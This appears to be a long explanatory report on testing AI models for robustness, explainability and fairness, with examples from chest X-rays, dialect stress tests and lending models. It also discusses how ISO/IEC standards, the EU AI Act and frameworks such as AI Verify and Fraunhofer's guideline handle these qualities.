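A model's average performance on medical images can stay almost the same while the gap between groups changes, as in the blurred X-ray example. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added realistic noise to chest X-rays, cleaned them with three kinds of AI reconstruction, and gave the results to a diagnostic model. Average AUROC over 12 findings changed by about 1%. They also compared error rates between groups for each of the 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction method.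 The gap between the sexes grew significantly in 8 combinations and shrank significantly in none. The age gap grew in 4 and shrank in 8.

Most of these changes were small compared with the diagnostic model's existing gaps, although some shifted sensitivity or specificity by about 5 points. The researchers found no significant changes for race, but the margins of error were large, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

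Small groups often make it hard to compare a model's performance across demographic groups. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal photographs, measures gaps between age and sex groups and separately measures robustness to poor image quality. It compares demographic groups in only three of its ten datasets, because the comparison needs suitable records and large enough groups. Even in those three, separate scores could miss a failure like the one among the hospital's older patients, which shows up only when the tester measures robustness within each group.

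### Dialects and languages

For language models, the people at a disadvantage may be those who write differently from whoever wrote the benchmark. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used software to rewrite requests to an email assistant in four varieties of English without changing the task. With GPT-5.6-terra, accuracy on questions about emails was 92.8% before rewriting and fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points, least for Singapore English and most for Indian English. On ToolTalk, where the assistant carries out tasks with tools, the success rate was 52.7% before rewriting. It fell by 14.7 points for Indian English and did not fall for Black South African English.

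The assistant usually still found the right email, so most of the loss on the questions came from what it did next. The software applied the dialect rules at full strength, and real emails probably contain fewer dialect features, so the test may exaggerate the losses. Chen and colleagues describe the rewritten requests as stress tests, not as samples of how people write.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger falls in accuracy, of 5 to 16 points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another, with Singaporean and African American English among the worst affected. These figures cover only questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, where accuracy can only fall, so some of the loss may be ordinary inconsistency in the models' answers.

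Testers must also choose which features of a dialect to test. In *DialectGen* (2025), dialect grammar lowered the score of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by 1.5%, while dialect vocabulary lowered it by 23%. In a separate set of Indian English prompts, replacing a single word lowered the score by 37%. A developer who tested only grammar could truthfully report that the generator was robust to dialect.

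*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages and tested 18 open models. English was among the most robust languages, and performance dropped more in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The Arabic result is less certain, because Arabic readers did not find the simulated mistakes more natural than random ones. Even so, a company that tests typing mistakes only in English will probably overestimate how well its model handles them in other languages.

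### Whether robust training narrows the gaps

Making a model more robust can make its accuracy less equal across categories. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on adversarial examples from ten categories of small pictures. Its error on unaltered pictures rose by 23.5 points for cats, from 11.3% to 34.8%, and by 4.3 points for cars. The training also protected cats less against attack, reducing the error from 100% to 82.7% for cats and to 34.3% for cars. Each category had the same number of pictures, so a shortage of cat pictures was not the cause. In a simplified mathematical case, the researchers proved that robust training shifts the boundary between categories in favour of the easier one. The result may not carry over from categories of object to groups of people.

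Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, studied groups of people, using 45,222 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacks changed numerical entries such as age and working hours. The gap in the table is the share of men the model predicts to be high earners minus the share of women, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. The figures are for the simpler of their two models:

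| Training | Gap without attack | Gap under attack | Balanced accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0 | 23.9 | 64.1% |
| Robust | 18.5 | 19.2 | 71.9% |
| Robust, with a limit on the gap | 9.1 | 9.2 | 67.3% |

Robust training prevented most of the gap's growth under attack (86% for this model and 90% for a small neural network), but it left the original gap almost unchanged. This would count as a success in a robustness test because the gap is stable, even though it remains at about 19 points.

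The results are less favourable on another measure. Among people who really were high earners, the simpler model recognised a larger share of the men than of the women, and robust training widened that difference on unaltered data from 12.2 to 17.3 points. The increase is uncertain because the difference varied by 4 or 5 points across only three runs. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work in which robust training worsened a related measure on the same kind of records.

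Limiting the gap in predictions halved that gap and lowered balanced accuracy under attack by 4.6 points. It also reversed the difference in recognition rates, so that both models now recognised a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. This is another example of the conflict between fairness metrics.

Developers can sometimes narrow gaps between groups if they aim to. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) describes a training method that reduced age gaps in two sets of medical images with little loss of AUROC, even as the test patients' ages diverged from those in the training data. But Wohlrapp and colleagues had limited success with two methods of reducing bias in their reconstruction software. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies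 for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that higher overall performance did not consistently reduce the gaps either.

### Treating similar people similarly

One definition of fairness has the same mathematical form as robustness. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L·d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and f gives each person's probability of each outcome. The d on the right measures how different the people are, the d on the left measures how differently the system treats them, and L is a constant. A network with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the same inequality, with two images in place of two people.

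Probabilities are important here because a lender that could only answer yes or no would have to give the same answer to any two applicants less than 1/L apart. By the chain argument behind Hornischer's theorem, everyone would then get the same answer, provided that steps shorter than 1/L connect any applicant to any other. Probabilities can change gradually, but they make decisions near the boundary random, so two identical applicants may get different answers.

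Someone also has to define the distance between inputs, and even for images, the definition changes what counts as a small alteration. Tocchetti and colleagues describe several measures, including L∞, which treats a faint change to every pixel as smaller than a strong change to one pixel, and L0, which does the reverse. People can at least look at an altered image and check that it still shows the same lungs. They have no such check for whether two loan applicants with equal incomes and debts are similar when one of them spent two years caring for a parent.

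Suppose L = 1 and each year out of work adds 0.2 to the distance. The two applicants are then 0.4 apart, and the lender may approve one with 90% probability and the other with 50%. If years spent caring for a relative don't count, the distance is zero and the lender must give both the same chance of approval. Repayment data can show whether such a gap in employment predicts default, but not whether it is a fair reason to refuse someone.

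A simpler test changes only a protected attribute, such as sex, and counts how many outputs change, so there is no need to define a full distance. Freiesleben and Grote treat this as a kind of robustness, with the prediction as the target and the attribute as the modifier. The test can expose crude discrimination, but it misses discrimination that works through other information. The models in Rivas and Frank's study never received a person's sex, so this test would have found no changes, despite the gap of about 19 points. The census records also include whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals the sex of many people in them.

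The tester could also change "husband" to "wife", and then perhaps the occupation and the working hours. At some point the altered record describes a different person, and testers will disagree about where. A tester who thinks long hours are a legitimate reason for a prediction will leave the hours alone, but one who thinks women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid work may want to change them.

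Hiding the attribute inside the model is no more reliable. Gupta and colleagues found that the early layers of a chest X-ray network carried the least information about race but produced the largest gaps between groups. In medicine, an output should sometimes change with a protected attribute, because the normal range for some blood tests differs between men and women.

### A robust system with an unjust purpose

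A government wants to identify members of a religious minority from street cameras so that it can detain them. Its software works in rain, at night and when people cover part of their faces, and it is equally accurate for men and women and for young and old. The software would pass a demanding robustness test, but any improvement in its performance would do more harm to the people it is meant to find.

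In robustness testing, someone who wears make-up designed to confuse the cameras counts as an attacker, even though they are only trying to stay free. A less robust system would detain people outside the minority by mistake, which is also terrible. But that is a reason not to build the system, since detaining only the intended people would not make it acceptable.

Less extreme cases are more common. Nanda and colleagues demonstrated robustness bias using models that predict age from faces, a task they called flawed and ethically questionable. Robustness makes a system's behaviour more dependable, which is valuable only if the behaviour is worth having. Making an age-prediction model equally robust for every group would remove the bias they measured but would not address their objection to the task.

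### Applicants who respond to a lending model

Freiesleben and Grote describe a lending model that is fair across groups at first. After a few months, the more privileged applicants have learned to game it, and the model sets higher interest rates for marginalised groups.

This can happen without any change in the disadvantaged group. In an invented example, groups A and B each include 100 applicants who score 580 to 599, of whom 70% would repay, and 100 who score 600 to 619, of whom 90% would repay. The lender wants at least 85% of borrowers in each 20-point band to repay, so it approves applicants who score 600 or above.

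People in group A then learn tricks that add 20 points to their scores without making them more likely to repay. The band from 600 to 619 now contains 100 people from A, of whom 70 would repay, and 100 from B, of whom 90 would. Only 80% of the band would repay, so the lender raises the cut-off to 620. The same people from group A get loans as before, but group B loses 100 loans, 90 of which would have been repaid.

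A test on past applications would not reveal this, because past applicants were not responding to the new model. The tester would have to simulate how people might react, and account for some groups getting better advice than others. Retraining the model on newer data may help, but people can then adapt to the new version. According to Freiesleben and Grote, stable states, in which the model stays accurate and causes no further shifts, exist only under very demanding conditions.

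The model also should not be robust to everything applicants do. Paying off a debt and moving it between accounts may both raise a score, but only paying it off makes the applicant more likely to repay a new loan. A model that ignored both would be hard to game but would give people no way to improve their chances. The tester therefore has to separate honest improvement from gaming, which requires knowing what causes people to repay and judging what lenders may reasonably expect of them.

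### Leaving the thresholds to others

Many testers would reply that their job is only to report the numbers, and that the hospital, the lender or the legislator should decide what is acceptable. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument since the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need only say how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave others to act on it.

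Jeffrey's division of labour works well for the tolerance. A tester has no special authority to decide how many missed patients are acceptable, and can report a fall of 4 points without calling it a pass. Two hospitals with different numbers of radiologists can use the same result and reach different decisions. Someone still has to set the tolerance, and a provider with a product to sell is not neutral. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving metrics or thresholds, and they worry that vague standards would leave providers to make arbitrary choices.

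The separation works less well for averages. The tester can publish results by group and let readers weight them, but cannot publish results for every possible group. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups make 32 combinations. If the 1,000 urgent X-rays were spread evenly, each combination would have about 31, and a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. With so many small groups, some will look bad by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues note that a gap between the best and worst groups will appear even if the model works equally well for everyone. Rudner's argument therefore applies here too, because the tester has to decide how strong the evidence must be before reporting a gap, and weigh false alarms about unfairness against missed cases of it.

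Testers can report their numbers and leave the value judgements to others. This works least well for the choice of target and input changes, because testers have to make it before there are any numbers to report. If nobody tests Indian English or blurred X-rays of older patients, the people who set the thresholds will have no results to apply them to. Testers can still share these choices by publishing the test plan in advance and asking radiologists and patients which failures they fear most. Older patients might well ask about blurred images, since many of them find it hard to keep still.

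## Which communities, standards and laws cover each question

Robustness, explainability and ethics have separate research communities, and standards and laws mostly treat them separately too. A specialist in only one of these subjects could easily miss the problem in the invented test of the X-ray model, which was less accurate for older patients than for younger ones only when the images were blurred. Someone who studies attacks might search for the most damaging pixel changes and ignore age, while someone who studies fairness might compare the age groups on sharp images and find no difference.

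### What each research community counts as a result

Researchers were attacking spam filters by 2004, but the modern study of adversarial examples dates from 2013, when Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded a detector of malicious PDF files and Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make image networks give wrong answers. This community counts an attack that works within a stated limit as a result, and also a defence that survives attack. Many defences soon fail. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. Small pictures of frogs and lorries are good enough for this work because it tests whether the answer changes, and the answer doesn't have to be useful to anyone.

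DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. It wanted models that people could understand and trust to the right degree, without much loss of accuracy. According to the programme's retrospective, its teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people. Such tests measure how explanations change what users do or believe. Users might predict the system's behaviour better, notice more of its mistakes, or simply report that they are satisfied, which is much easier to achieve. Many explainability papers from outside the programme involve no users and report a measure of faithfulness instead.

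The fairness community started with a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2014. In 2018 it got its own conference, now called FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency), where lawyers and social scientists publish alongside computer scientists. The papers range from mathematical proofs to arguments that nobody should build a certain product. At the 2018 conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported on commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs. They tested it on a more varied set of faces, without altering any images. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. By Freiesleben and Grote's definition, this was a robustness test with the error rate as the target and the group as the modifier, although few people at the conference would have used that term.

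### How rarely the researchers work together

The best numbers on this division come from *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which compared research in AI ethics and AI safety. AI safety includes much of the work on robustness and explainability. The study collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those with at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Only 609 of these (9.5%) had keywords from both lists.

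Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

These figures probably exaggerate the separation. By Roytburg and Miller's own count, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, with keywords from both lists, but the percentages leave no room for a mixed group. For every link between the fields, they imply 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, and

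(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

Every link in the calculation therefore lies within safety, within ethics or between the two. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, so any link between the fields must involve an author with a mixed record. The calculation must have assigned at least some of these authors to one side. However, a single stray keyword is enough to make a record mixed, so the 51% overstates how many people work in both fields.

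Another problem is that researchers' labels come from their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this effect along with any real preference for one's own field.

Other measurements in the study suggest a smaller gap. A chain of at most five co-author links connected a safety author to a given ethics author in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, compared with 52.9% with shuffled labels. Relying on so few authors could make the connection fragile, but most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than anything specific to safety or ethics.

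The result also depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) re-sorted 4,317 of the same papers, using a separate "reliability" class for robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability. Its labels matched Roytburg and Miller's for 81.1% of their ethics papers but only 27.3% of their safety papers. It moved about a third of the papers they had placed under safety or explainability into the reliability class. People who study robustness and explainability may therefore belong to neither side in the dispute between safety and ethics, which is largely about whether concern about distant catastrophes distracts from present harms.

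Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that the two groups' work overlaps in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the research literature. They found a great deal of safety work on practical problems with existing systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability, and argue that it continues the older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They think that defining AI safety by the risk of human extinction drives away people who would otherwise contribute. This is compatible with the co-authorship study, since two groups can work on similar problems without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller themselves describe the overlap in subject matter as significant and think the barriers are more social than intellectual.

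Their proposed remedy includes shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attacks and meet a fairness criterion at the same time. That would be an improvement, but a model could pass each part separately and still fail the older patients.

### ISO/IEC documents on each question

ISO and IEC have also published separate documents on robustness, explainability and ethics. Their technical reports provide information but don't set requirements. Technical specifications can set requirements, but usually cover subjects that are still developing. Full international standards need wider agreement than either.

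The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess neural networks. Part 2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove that a network has a property, such as a stable output, over a chosen range of inputs. TS 6254, the 2025 specification on explainability, describes ways to explain models to different audiences. TR 24368, a technical report from 2022, gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns and states that it does not advocate any particular set of values.

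| Document | Subject | Contains a test? |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness | No, but surveys test methods |
| 24029-2 | Robustness | Yes, a method of proof, with no general pass mark |
| TS 6254 | Explainability | No, guidance on approaches |
| TR 24368 | Ethics | No, an overview |

Two suppliers could both follow ISO/IEC 24029-2 carefully and prove quite different things about their models, because each can choose which property to prove and over what range of inputs.

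Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists a series on testing AI and guidance on societal and ethical concerns among the ISO/IEC projects under development. It also lists a published European standard on ethics, EN 18274:2026, which sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. This may be sensible, since people disagree less about what an ethicist should know than about what an ethicist should conclude. But the standard applies to the assessor rather than the system, so a hospital couldn't use it to check an AI system that manages its X-ray queue.

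### Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Three neighbouring articles contain much of what concerns robustness and explainability:

| Article | What the provider has to do | Example for an X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Let deployers interpret the output and use it properly, and supply instructions | State the model's sensitivity and what could lower it |
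| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it | Let radiologists reorder the queue |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of each throughout the system's life | Limit the fall in sensitivity on a new scanner |

Under Article 13, the instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (the properties covered by Article 15) for which the provider has tested the system, along with any known circumstances that could affect them. Where appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people. A hospital that buys a high-risk system should therefore receive its robustness results without having to ask for them. It is less likely to receive an explanation of each output, because Article 13 requires information for explaining outputs only "where applicable".

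No single article of the EU AI Act covers ethics. The rules on data require providers to look for bias, and the rules on risk management cover risks to fundamental rights. The impact assessment under Article 27 adds some duties for deployers. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, however robust or explainable the system is.

The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed important duties, eased the requirements for some categories of business and prohibited further practices. The main change for Articles 13 to 15 is that they will apply later. They will cover the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from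 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

The X-ray model would probably fall under the later date, because software that helps doctors decide whom to see first is usually a medical device. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the European Commission must also adopt rules specifying which of the Act's requirements may be limited for AI in such products. Until it does, the model's supplier cannot be sure how much of Article 15 will apply, which gives it another reason to wait.

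### The missing standard on robustness

European standards are supposed to define an "appropriate" level of robustness more precisely, leaving providers less freedom to choose their own. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write a standard, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it. National standards bodies then collect comments in a public enquiry. If the Commission accepts the finished text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities presume that a provider who follows such a standard complies with the corresponding part of the law. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to prove it themselves.

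By October 2026, the Official Journal had published the reference to only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. A provider can use the standard to show that it has procedures for such things as testing systems and correcting faults, but having a procedure for robustness tests doesn't show that a system passes them.

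The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, unsuitable, although accepting it could have saved time. It cited "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. The Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas a company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own objectives, which an X-ray supplier might do very well even while patients wait too long.

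The status of the draft on accuracy and robustness is unclear. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, still titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness" but describes it as covering the transparency of AI systems. Portail Qualité and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* both list the same draft under "Transparency". DIN also lists a new Part 4 on accuracy and a new Part 5 on robustness, both begun on 4 August 2026. The committee has apparently moved accuracy and robustness out of Part 2 and into separate projects.

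If so, the robustness standard may come too late. According to DIN, work on Part 2 started on 9 September 2025 and the draft is due in January 2027, about 16 months later. At the same pace, Part 5 would reach that stage in December 2027, just as the first high-risk rules begin to apply, and the committee would still have to finish the text and get the Commission's approval. The committee may move faster if it can reuse earlier work. It also seems to have needed more people, since StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an appeal for experts in the two subjects to join.

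A different working group handles deliberate attacks. Its draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples and went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The European drafts thus separate accidents from attacks, roughly as NIST did. But a tester might use a worst-case search to find the combination of blur and low contrast that most degrades the X-ray model's performance, and it isn't clear which standard would require that test.

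To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to hand late drafts to small groups and to skip the final formal vote on any draft that passes its enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. This probably saves months, but it also gives national bodies one fewer chance to object, and critics already thought that too few people had a say.

### Whether technical committees should settle questions of rights

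European standards have long covered matters such as the strength of building materials. Standards for the AI Act must also cover bias and human oversight, and critics object to private committees making decisions that affect people's rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took the matter to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. The group relied on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and a 2024 judgment that found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. It argued that people should then also be able to find out who writes the standards. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) had counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that about 55% came from companies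 or consultancies.

The European Commission defended the committees in February 2026, with a statement from CEN and CENELEC attached. The Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the specifications. It added that applying the strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude the people who build AI systems. The committees do not make the final decision, because Commission officials attend the meetings and check the finished text, and national governments and the European Parliament can object to it afterwards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

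The Commission also disputed that industry dominates. Trade unions and organisations for consumers, small businesses and the environment all have EU-funded representatives following the work. A questionnaire within JTC 21 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' figure of 55%, but a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in one survey and as a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results are on a password-protected platform, where the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission said it did not know the experts' other affiliations either.

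Its argument about expertise is convincing for much of the work, since few members of parliament could write a good test of how a system handles corrupted images. It is less convincing for fairness. The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests. If the committee required equal miss rates instead of equal predictive value in the draft standard on bias, it would be making a moral choice that reasonable people dispute. Leaving the choice open would mean that each provider makes it. Setting a tolerance in a robustness standard would raise the same problem.

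Legislators can make some of these choices themselves, without a committee. Under Article 14, for example, deployers of certain systems that identify people from a distance may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule reflects a judgement about how much protection people deserve. But legislators could hardly set such rules for every scanner and every kind of blur. They could reasonably decide whose errors matter most and leave committees to work out how to measure them.

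Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, spent more than a year on the complaint. In April 2026, she pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. She called these issues significant because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

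The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account and that its review of their work was meaningful. However, she encouraged the Commission to press them to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), with the request for openness in its headline.

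The inquiry was about how the Commission supervises the committees, so the decision leaves open the larger question of whether they should decide such things at all. Published minutes would show when a committee had defined fairness and who had argued for what, but they would not give it any more authority to do so. The rules may change anyway, since the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

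### The American and British approaches

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law like the AI Act, so both rely more on voluntary guidance. If NIST makes the changes that the White House ordered, its revised framework could keep the entries on robustness and explainability intact but include less about the people AI systems harm. American companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU would still have to address fundamental rights.

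The British government has concentrated on the people who assess AI systems. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for a market of independent firms that do this work. The department considered accrediting the firms and certifying their methods, but chose to begin with the professionals themselves, partly because the standards to check against were not mature. It promised to bring organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of necessary skills, and set up an £11 million fund for new assessment methods.

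A weakness of starting with professionals is that a well-trained assessor with no agreed tolerance for falls in sensitivity still has to invent one or accept one from the client, who is paying for the assessment. Yet the British plan could help with a problem that the European standards don't address. An assessor who had to understand attacks, explanations and fairness well enough to earn a certificate might think to split the blurred X-rays by patient age.

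For an X-ray model, medical device regulators in both countries matter more than either document. They can require evidence that the software is safe and works for its stated purpose, but they don't decide whether a particular hospital should buy it.

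## Combining the findings into a decision

The hospital now has robustness results for its scanners, tested explanations and an ethical assessment report, and must decide whether to use the model. The three main ways to combine such findings into one verdict are a weighted score, a minimum for each quality, and a written argument known as an assurance case.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score multiplies the result for each quality by a weight and adds up the products:

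S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

Each q is a result between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the X-ray model scores 0.95 for robustness, 0.90 for explainability and 0.20 for fairness, and the pass mark is 0.65. With equal weights, its overall score is 2.05/3, or 0.68, so it passes. It would still pass with 0.10 for fairness. The high scores for robustness and explainability make up for the very low fairness score, although stable outputs and good explanations don't help the patients whom the model treats unfairly.

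Giving fairness more weight changes the decision only if the weight is large enough. If the other two qualities share the rest equally, the model passes when fairness has 35% of the weight and fails when it has 40%, and testing cannot determine which weight is right. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root gives low scores more influence than averaging does. The result is 0.56, so the model fails, but it would pass with a fairness score of 0.33.

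### A minimum for each quality

If the hospital required at least 0.65 for every quality, the model would fail. NIST partly supports this approach by describing trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics against one another.

Minimums work well for sensitivity, which has an obvious scale, but badly for qualities with no agreed scale. Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and a model can satisfy one definition of fairness by violating another, so a fairness score of 0.20 depends on a disputed choice of definition. There is no unit for measuring whether software should order the queue at all. The hospital could set a yes-or-no condition instead, such as a working complaints procedure, but such conditions are easy to meet on paper.

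Setting a minimum for each test can also rule out good systems. If a sound model has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model that fails one minimum may still be much better than the queue it would replace.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The hospital might start with the claim that it is acceptable to use the model to order its X-ray queue. It would then divide this into smaller claims until it had evidence for each:

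- The model finds at least 85% of urgent cases in every age group, even on blurred images (robustness tests).
- It does not depend on the scanner mark (feature attributions, and a test with the mark covered).
- Radiologists notice and correct bad rankings (records from a trial).
- Urgent patients wait less than they did before, and no group of them waits longer (the same trial).

Those making these claims also have to explain why the claims are enough and what would overturn them, such as a new scanner. The claims don't need a common scale, and missing evidence is easy to spot because it leaves a claim unsupported.

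The method comes from safety engineering. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case to a regulator. But the people who write such a case usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. It would be sensible to have an independent reviewer try to argue that the system is unsafe.

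### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, in May 2022. It released the code in June 2023 and extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The framework covers 11 principles. For fairness, explainability and robustness, a company can load its model and test data into the software, which runs technical tests without examining the model's inner workings. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes these tests for models that work with tables or images, and 85 criteria in 11 process checklists. For principles without a technical test, such as accountability, the assessment relies on the checklists and the company's documents.

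The software then produces a report. The company or an independent assessor can do the work, which "verifies claimed performance", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). When it launched AI Verify, Singapore said the framework did not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was free from bias. The reader of the report therefore has to judge whether a measured gap is small enough and whether a documented process is adequate.

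The online version of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has ten checks for robustness, six for fairness and one for explainability. A buyer who simply counted the completed checks would give robustness ten times the weight of explainability, although nobody chose that weighting.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, presents a scheme that does end in a verdict. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Robustness belongs to reliability, and explainability to transparency.

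The assessor first rates the potential damage from a failure in each dimension as low, medium or high, and ignores dimensions rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did no damage, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well. For each dimension rated medium or high, the assessor analyses the risks, sets criteria, and collects documents and test results. The assessor then judges whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable.

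Only at the end does the assessor weigh the dimensions against one another:

| Remaining risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Negligible in every dimension | Trustworthy |
| Unacceptable in any dimension | Not trustworthy |
| Some not negligible, but none unacceptable | Trustworthy only if conflicts between dimensions make these risks practically unavoidable |

The scheme therefore combines a minimum requirement with an argument. Under the last row, the X-ray model would fail if it had a moderate fairness problem that the developers could fix without harming any other dimension, even if the risk were "acceptable".

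Poretschkin and colleagues set no general thresholds, because a threshold that suits one application may be too lax or too strict for another. For example, mistakes matter less in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that checks signatures on contracts. The assessor has to justify each target range, and someone in the organisation must approve the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. This leaves much of the judgement to people who may want the system to pass, although an outside assessor can repeat the tests.

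### Which trade-offs are real

Assessors who excuse risks because of trade-offs need evidence that the trade-offs exist. With current methods, making a model robust against worst-case changes reduces its accuracy, as it did in Hu and colleagues' certified models.

But training networks to resist attacks now sacrifices less accuracy on unaltered pictures. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network that classified about 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and about 46% under attack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and far more training pictures to reach about 94% on unaltered pictures and 74% under a stronger attack. Ordinary networks can still exceed 99% on unaltered pictures.

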